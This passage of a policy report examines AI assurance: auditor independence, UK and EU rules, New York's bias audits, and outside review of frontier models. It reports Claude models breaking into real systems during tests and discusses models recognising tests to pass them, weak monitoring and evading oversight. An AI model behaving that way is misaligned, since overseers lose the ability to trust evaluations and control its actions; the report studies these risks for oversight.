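Gujarat also had dozens of certified firms that could do much the same job, and each plant visit took about a day. A reviewer may need weeks to understand one AI system, so randomly assigning a new reviewer every year would waste much of the fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this, such as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books.

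The plant operators had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could close their plants. Many AI reviews are not backed by such authority. Supply Ontario approved the AI scribes despite the errors its evaluators recorded, so changing who paid the evaluators would have made no difference.

The fraud in Gujarat was crude, and the trial gives no reason to assume that 29% of AI reviews are false. The trial lasted two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. But the low price of audits was a warning sign, and it would be one for AI reviews too. The manual checks for the benefits model take 4,150 hours, so a firm that offers to repeat them all for the price of a week's work will not actually do so.

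### Competence

The auditors in Gujarat had the right degrees, so their false reports weren't mainly a failure of skill. The right qualifications for auditing AI are less clear. The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need. All auditors need to know about risks, regulation and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Technical assessors also need a deep understanding of complex models, while governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy.

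One person will seldom have all the expertise a review needs. Reviewing an AI scribe takes a clinician who can tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one, a statistician who can work out how many notes to test, and someone who understands the security of medical records. A review team is therefore competent if its members can together check every claim they were hired to check. A firm full of excellent security testers is not competent to judge whether a scribe gets drug names right.

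A reviewer's employer usually vouches for her competence, and has an interest in doing so. The UK government found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. A professional body can set a standard for individuals and keep a register of those who meet it. Someone must then vouch for whoever awards the qualification. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, does this.

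When the government reviewed the market in September 2025, no organisation with UKAS accreditation offered a certificate of competence in AI assurance. The certification company PECB (2026) has since announced that UKAS accredited it on 18 August 2026 to certify people who implement and audit AI under two schemes. Both schemes concern ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified auditor should therefore know how to audit a company's AI policies and controls, but may never have tested a model.

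A client can also test the reviewer. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist Rahman's proposal that whoever hires a monitor should change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. The benefits department could give the firm a copy of the model with five planted faults, such as a lower threshold for flagging claims from one region. A reviewer who notices only half of such faults would find all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This test gives more direct evidence than most certificates could, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

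### The UK roadmap

The roadmap of September 2025 is the British government's plan for a market in outside reviews of AI. In it, the UK government identifies four problems:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** Firms struggle to find people who combine technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and there is no clear route into the work.
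- **Information.** Clients hold back what reviewers need, out of concern for trade secrets or because they don't know what to share.
- **Innovation.** New AI capabilities need new tests, but investors have little incentive to fund them and researchers have few places to collaborate.

Even if a market solved all four of these problems, its highly skilled reviewers would still depend for their next job on the companies they examine, which is the problem in Gujarat.

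The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Model | What earns the mark | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual reviewer | Firms can show that their staff have the right skills | It needs courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Clients know what they are buying | It is slow and costly, and may fix a method before experts agree on it |
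| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Clients get a visible sign of a credible firm | There are few standards to assess firms against |

It chose to begin with professionalisation. Assurance firms' services are so varied and bespoke that it would be hard to write general requirements for all of them. Certifying their methods would mean relying on standards that are new and not yet widely used. In cyber security, where a similar scheme exists, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided it costs too much. People can carry their skills from one type of job to another, and existing professional bodies can help to assess them.

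Certifying individuals is a sensible first step, though the government admits that even for individuals it would be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It expects to start with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. But a certificate does little about the conditions they work under. An auditor whose employer tells her to soften a finding needs the right to refuse and somewhere to report the request.

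### The size of the market

The government values the British market for AI assurance at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured as gross value added (roughly what firms produce minus what they buy from others). The estimate comes from a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024).

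The 524 firms that DSIT counts in the market are not all independent reviewers. They include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 organisations that do assurance in-house. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they contribute £0.36 billion. Much of what the market sells is advice, training or software. The roadmap also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms but doesn't explain how that number relates to the 524.

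Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts that the market will be worth £6.53 billion in 2035 if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, or about 18.5% a year from 2024. The roadmap's forecast for 2035 is £18.8 billion if Britain overcomes the barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year, and the roadmap doesn't show the calculation. The minister writes "over" £18.8 billion in the roadmap's foreword, but the statement to Parliament of the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), says the market could be worth "as much as" that. The £18.8 billion figure is best treated as an aspiration. Neither forecast is evidence about the quality of the reviews.

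### What the consortium had done by late 2026

The roadmap promised a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession. The government launched it nine months later, in June 2026, for an initial year, according to *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. BCS leads the consortium, whose other members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society.

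BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks, which include a skills framework, requirements for access to information, and a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering signatories. The code is meant to include standards on independence. The consortium will also consider how internal assurance should relate to third-party assurance, and whether the profession needs certification or only a register.

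By late September 2026, the code, the skills framework and the work on information were under way but unfinished, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The government had planned to open an £11 million innovation fund to applicants that spring, but techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens". In the same month, O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* that the deputy president of BCS had called assurance an emerging field whose career routes are still developing. On 30 November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described the consortium as still "driving work on the profession" and mentioned no finished code or framework. The clearest completed step is the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement at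 the National Physical Laboratory.

The five tests apply to the consortium too. BSI sells certification, BCS is a membership body that may register the new professionals, and techUK, which leads the industry advisory group, represents companies that build and buy AI. They are involved because they know the field, but a demanding code could raise their costs or shrink their market. A published record of who objected to which requirement would help outsiders judge the code.

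### Accredited certifiers and ISO/IEC 42001

Accreditation of firms has moved faster than the profession in one narrow area, AI management systems. These are the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for them. A certifier audits these arrangements and issues a certificate, and an accreditation body checks the certifier.

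| Who vouches | For what | Under which standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS | A certifier's competence and impartiality | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Whether each certificate is deserved |
| The certifier | An organisation's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether any particular model is safe |

A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for certifiers that work on AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new market. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and another twelve applying. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to be accredited, and others have been accredited since.

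UKAS tests applicants partly through "witnessed assessments", in which its staff watch the certifier at work. This should reveal whether the certifier's auditors know their job. It is a weaker check on their honesty than Gujarat's unannounced visits, because the auditors know UKAS is watching. The organisation that wants the certificate also normally chooses and pays the certifier, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

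Suppose the benefits department applies for a certificate. The certifier would examine areas that UKAS lists for the standard, such as leadership, risk management, controls and how the department evaluates performance. It could find that the department has a policy on fairness, a named owner for each model, and a routine for setting limits and testing against them. The department could have all of these and still set a limit of ten percentage points instead of two, in which case disabled claimants would still wait for their money far more often than others. The certificate is worth having because a well-run organisation is more likely to notice such a problem, but the model itself still needs to be tested.

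Publicity can obscure this difference. When the certifier ISOQAR gained accreditation, the summary of Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) said manufacturers could get independent assurance "that their AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". A reader could easily take this to mean that somebody has tested the systems. The public may be especially likely to do so, since DSIT found in focus groups with 35 people that participants judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks.

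### Insiders and outsiders

The department's internal auditors can ask the claims office how long the queue is. They know why an earlier team abandoned a data source, and they can read the change log the day someone updates it. An outside firm has to negotiate access to this information and may leave before the next version arrives. Internal auditors can also raise problems early without anyone worrying about trade secrets.

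Internal reviewers' pay and careers depend on the organisation they are examining. Outsiders have more freedom to report bad news, if the terms of their contract protect them, and they may recognise a fault they have seen elsewhere. They are also more convincing to people who distrust the department. According to the UK government, the public cares as much about who does the assurance as about how they do it.

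A reviewer's separation from the people who want a good result may matter more than having a different employer. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, which was closer to the business. By the same reasoning, a department's internal auditors should report to its audit committee instead of to the director who wants the model in use.

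Combining insiders and outsiders can offset some of the weaknesses of each. Insiders can do most of the testing while an outside firm repeats a random part of it, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose the department's auditors run 50 tests a year and the firm repeats ten. If the auditors falsify five results, the firm has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of them. If they falsify only one, the chance is 20%, so the penalty for a false result has to be serious. The firm must pick its sample after the auditors have filed their results, or the auditors will know which tests to do carefully. Repeating tests also can't show that a needed test is missing, so the firm should spend part of its time running its own tests.

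Another arrangement takes the choice of reviewer away from the organisation under review. A regulator or central department could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each high-risk system for three years at a fixed fee, and publish the reports. This would come closest to the Gujarat reforms, but with a longer term because reviewers need time to learn a system. There must be enough competent firms to fill the list, and the body keeping it must resist pressure to add weak ones.

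Buyers can also share the work. Buckley points out that most operators of essential services buy their AI, and that evidence several buyers can reuse would save them and their suppliers money. Supply Ontario was well placed to arrange this because it was buying for a whole province. It could have charged every scribe vendor the same fee, appointed one firm to test all 20 products, and given the results to every doctor. A doctor whose patients were unlike those in the tests would still have needed to run some tests of her own.

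## Can outsiders assure the most capable AI models?

An AI scribe does one task, so a tester can play it recorded consultations and count the drugs it records incorrectly. The general-purpose model it runs on may also write software, answer questions about chemistry and work for hours as an agent on a company's network. Brundage and colleagues call such models "frontier" if their performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Outsiders can already measure much of what a frontier model can do and check whether its developer followed its own rules. But neither outsiders nor developers have a reliable way to show that a very capable model has no hidden tendency to act against people's interests.

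### Why frontier models are harder to assure

The benefits department knows roughly which claims its model will process, so it can draw a fair sample of them. A frontier developer can't list its model's uses in advance, because customers keep finding new ones. It also runs many versions at once. Brundage and colleagues mention research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the main product may assess it correctly but miss a greater danger elsewhere in the company.

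Developers also use new models themselves before selling them, and may never sell them at all. In July 2026, no customer could use Anthropic's most capable model, which the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, identifies only as "Model 2". A reviewer who waited for a product launch might never have examined it.

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their frontier models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. Its staff found the fourth in transcripts the search had missed, while preparing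 material for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million, while three in the first 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is a better guide to tests with an accidental internet connection, because only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed signs that called for a closer look. Neither rate predicts how a model will behave on a new kind of work.

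Ordinary testing is also a poor way to show that a harm is very rare. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in a million, by the same calculation that required 299 correct notes to rule out an error rate of 1%. A popular model may handle more tasks than that in a day. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

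### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low, up from very low in its previous report. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that its controls would probably stop much of the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It also considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. It supports that judgement with four sub-claims, based on earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic says that each sub-claim alone makes such misalignment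 only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

The combined strength of Anthropic's four sources of evidence depends on how independent they are, as with the checks on MITRE's hospital robot. A model that can recognise tests and behave well in them could distort several of these sources at once.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. In response to the company's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but changed none of its conclusions.

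The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

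A reviewer can agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. This kind of catastrophe can happen only if a model has harmful aims, is able to act on them, and gets past the safeguards, so the risk is low if any one of these is unlikely enough. A reviewer can therefore agree that the risk is low because the model isn't capable of acting on harmful aims, without believing the developer's claims about what its aims are.

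Good test results may add little assurance if misaligned models often pass too. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of serious hidden misalignment at 5%, and a sound model always passes the alignment tests. If a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time because it recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 4.5% (0.045 ÷ 0.995). If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5% (0.005 ÷ 0.955). The value of a pass therefore depends on how often the tests catch a misaligned model, and nobody can measure that well without having misaligned models of the right kind to try them on.

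METR's reason for agreeing, that the models couldn't do much harm, also weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else at Anthropic gets worse. The review came out three months after the date the risk report covers, which is a long time at the current pace of development.

Under the accounting rules described earlier, a practitioner without enough evidence must qualify her conclusion or decline to give one. METR instead gave its best guess, along with its reasons and doubts. This is more useful to someone who has to act before better evidence exists, as long as they read those reasons and doubts as well as the words "risk was low".

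### What deeper access changed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access". They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

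METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examines the risks that arise when AI does AI research. The reviewers saw a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

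METR could freely publish its main conclusions in the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers must still take most of the basis for this November assessment on trust, although it was much deeper than the lightweight October review, which was published without redactions.

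Even with this access, METR could not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. For this reason, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is young, and that companies rarely make standardised claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She wants the evidence to be public because the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

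In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The published reviews weaken the charge of closeness, since METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can get a company to rewrite a document but cannot make it withdraw a model.

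### AVERI's four levels

Miles Brundage, formerly policy chief at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, describes AVERI as an advocate of independent safety audits for the top AI companies. In the proposal AVERI published that month, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). Several of the co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that might carry out such audits.

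| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors get | A claim it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems |
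| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments and staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Faults outside the sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
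| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January it estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. It compares the highest level to verifying arms control treaties, and suggests that the United States and China might need that level to check each other's compliance with safety standards.

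An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust from the company. In a conversation with Alan Rozenshtein about how to make safety evaluations proof against deception, Brundage called one difficulty the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). With AI, the company could cheat, but the model itself may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

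The levels deal much better with a dishonest company than with a misaligned model. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues allow for unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. An auditor could therefore know exactly how a company trained a model and still not know what the model would do with more power. The example claims for the higher levels cover training runs, restrictions and release rules, but not whether a model is safe.

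METR's October review does not fit neatly on this scale. The reviewers saw an unredacted risk argument, as in AAL-2, but did none of the model testing that AAL-1 requires. The team now embedded at Anthropic has enough access that it could support an AAL-2 audit. The arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which requires that an oversight body receive the auditors' full reports, that funding come from someone other than the audited company, and that auditors have authority to examine anything. METR lacks that authority because Anthropic can revoke its access.

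Other developers have given METR access for shorter periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot shows that rival companies will give the same evaluator access, which is necessary to compare them.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

None of the main European and American arrangements requires a company-wide audit like the one AVERI proposes. The European Union comes closest with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, and the AI Act itself lets a developer do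 the required evaluation in-house.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. They must send California summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

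In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this has become licensing in practice, since the government used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The arrangement provides for government testing, not an independent audit with published findings.

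Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). However, Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

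| Arrangement | Force | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Binding only on companies that sign | Required of signatories, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Not required; companies must disclose how far they used it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| US pre-release access | Officially voluntary | Government testing encouraged; no independent audit |
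| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised, with no legal penalty |

### Review before internal use

Outside review is most common just before release. The EU code and the American access arrangement both focus on this stage, and an AAL-1 audit suits it because the auditor can query a nearly finished model. After release, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some coverage, but they arrive months later.

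Training and the start of internal use are the least covered stages. Amodei's pledge extends to training processes, and AAL-3 auditors would review major training runs as they happen, but no law discussed here requires outsiders to observe training. Anthropic has its own review process before internal use, described in the risk report. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that its separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

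For a scribe or a benefits model, the main review can reasonably come just before public use, because little can go wrong until then. A frontier model may start writing its developer's software months before release, with access to systems that no customer can reach and before any outsider has reviewed it. Harm can also occur during testing. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

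A reviewer at this earlier point can examine the company's controls without settling whether the model is misaligned. She could ask which systems the model can reach, whether the monitoring covers everything it does there, who can cut off its access, and whether that person has ever tried. She could also test the monitoring by having people plant 59 harmful actions among the model's ordinary work without telling the monitoring team. If the monitors catch all 59, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of 5% or more for actions of that kind (0.95⁵⁹ < 0.05). The result would not cover every threat, because a capable model might hide its actions better than people can. It would still give the company a specific, testable claim about its controls, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest the company needs one.

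### Security and speed

Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The worry about security is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and every additional person with access is another possible leak.

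These reasons support controlling access more than refusing it. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to the security testers who try to break into their networks. A company can give auditors monitored devices or use clean rooms like those described earlier. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets a developer and an evaluator run an evaluation without exposing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

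Secure rooms don't solve the separate problem of secrecy towards the public. If Anthropic redacts evidence because it would help rivals, outsiders can't judge METR's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full audit report when the public gets a summary. A second evaluator could also read the unredacted evidence and publish whether METR's conclusion follows from it. A second review would be better than relying on one team, though it would not satisfy Cotra, who wants many more researchers to be able to argue about the evidence.

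Amodei says that Anthropic's efforts to raise standards across the industry are far more effective if the company stays at the frontier. Long delays would therefore harm safety as well as the company's competitive position. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and if every model needed one first, Anthropic might have a newer model before the audit was finished.

Auditors can avoid some of this delay by assessing the company at regular intervals. After its pilot with four developers, METR (2026) found this much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing a single model when it goes public. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they occur, and use automated monitoring for the fastest-changing parts. An audit conclusion would lapse when its assumptions no longer held.

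With regular reviews alone, a company could start using a much more capable model internally the week after the auditors left. A short review before internal use would close that gap, and evaluators who already have desks, accounts and background knowledge could do it in days. The delay would be small compared with those companies have already accepted. Cotra notes that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

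## Does assurance improve AI systems and justify trust in them?

Assurance can fail because reviewers miss a fault, the people who run the system don't fix it, or users trust the system despite the fault. In Ontario, evaluators found errors made by AI scribes, but the province approved the scribes anyway. Showing that assurance works therefore requires separate evidence on each possible failure.

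| Question | A study that would answer it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers find faults? | Researchers plant faults in a system and give copies to several review teams | The teams report most of the planted faults and few imaginary ones |
| Do the owners fix them? | Researchers choose at random which systems get a review, then measure errors in all of them a year later | The reviewed systems make fewer errors |
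| Does trust follow the facts? | Researchers show people good and bad systems, and attach an assurance report to some at random | People with the report rely more on the good systems and less on the bad ones |

Studies of trust have to include bad systems. Suppose doctors accept 70% of the notes from an accurate AI scribe and 70% from an inaccurate one. If an assurance report raises both figures to 90%, doctors trust both scribes more but are no better at judging which one deserves it. If acceptance instead rises to 90% for the accurate scribe and falls to 40% for the inaccurate one, the report has helped them judge which to trust. Researchers can't distinguish these results by only asking doctors whether assurance makes them more confident.

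Most of the evidence on AI is weaker than this. Kim and colleagues cite a review by Kuehnert and colleagues, which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence, even suggestive, that they were usable or effective. The figure covers only evidence supplied with the tools, so some may have support elsewhere, and an untested checklist may still work. But an organisation choosing among them usually has to rely mainly on the makers' descriptions.

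### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the longest-running test of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other laws against discrimination would apply.

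For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

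Nobody can tell whether about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a human's judgement. An employer that counts a tool's score for 40% of the decision and an interview for 60% needs no audit, while another that uses the same software but reverses the weights does need one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and applicants can't see the weights.

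When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. A missing audit might mean that the employer has broken the law, has no such tool, or has one that it considers exempt, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". An audit requirement is much less effective when the people subject to it can privately decide that it doesn't apply to them.

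### What the published audits found

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so even this limited kind of audit can reveal signs of a problem.

However, many of the audits were poor tests. About one report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and random scores tend to look fair whatever the real tool does.

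Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances half of white applicants and 90 of the 200 applicants known to be Black. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.9. Now suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 300, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool had advanced all 100, the ratio would be about 1.27.

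Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest. These percentages describe what the audits can't rule out, and they don't show that 28% or 70% of the tools discriminated.

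An audit can also follow the rules and measure the wrong thing. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate.

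It is still unknown whether the law has made hiring tools fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but the reports often didn't identify the version of the tool. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have fixed the tool, or the auditor might have used data on different applicants.

### Who checks the audits?

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to *NY State Audits Local Law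 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't get through and applicants can't tell whether the law covers the tool that rejected them.

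The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had caught about 6% of them. Of the New York evidence, this comparison comes closest to testing whether reviewers find faults, and it shows how much a review's findings can depend on the reviewer. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had broken the rules.

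All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so neither review provides evidence about the far larger number of employers that had not.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, set up ways to find breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified. The changes should therefore improve how the department handles complaints but do little to uncover breaches that nobody reports.

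The department has since become more active. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner who has a record of aggressive enforcement and whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. It also describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The extra staff could review audits more thoroughly, but they would still need a way to learn which employers use a tool and how much weight they give it.

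### Singapore's assurance pilot

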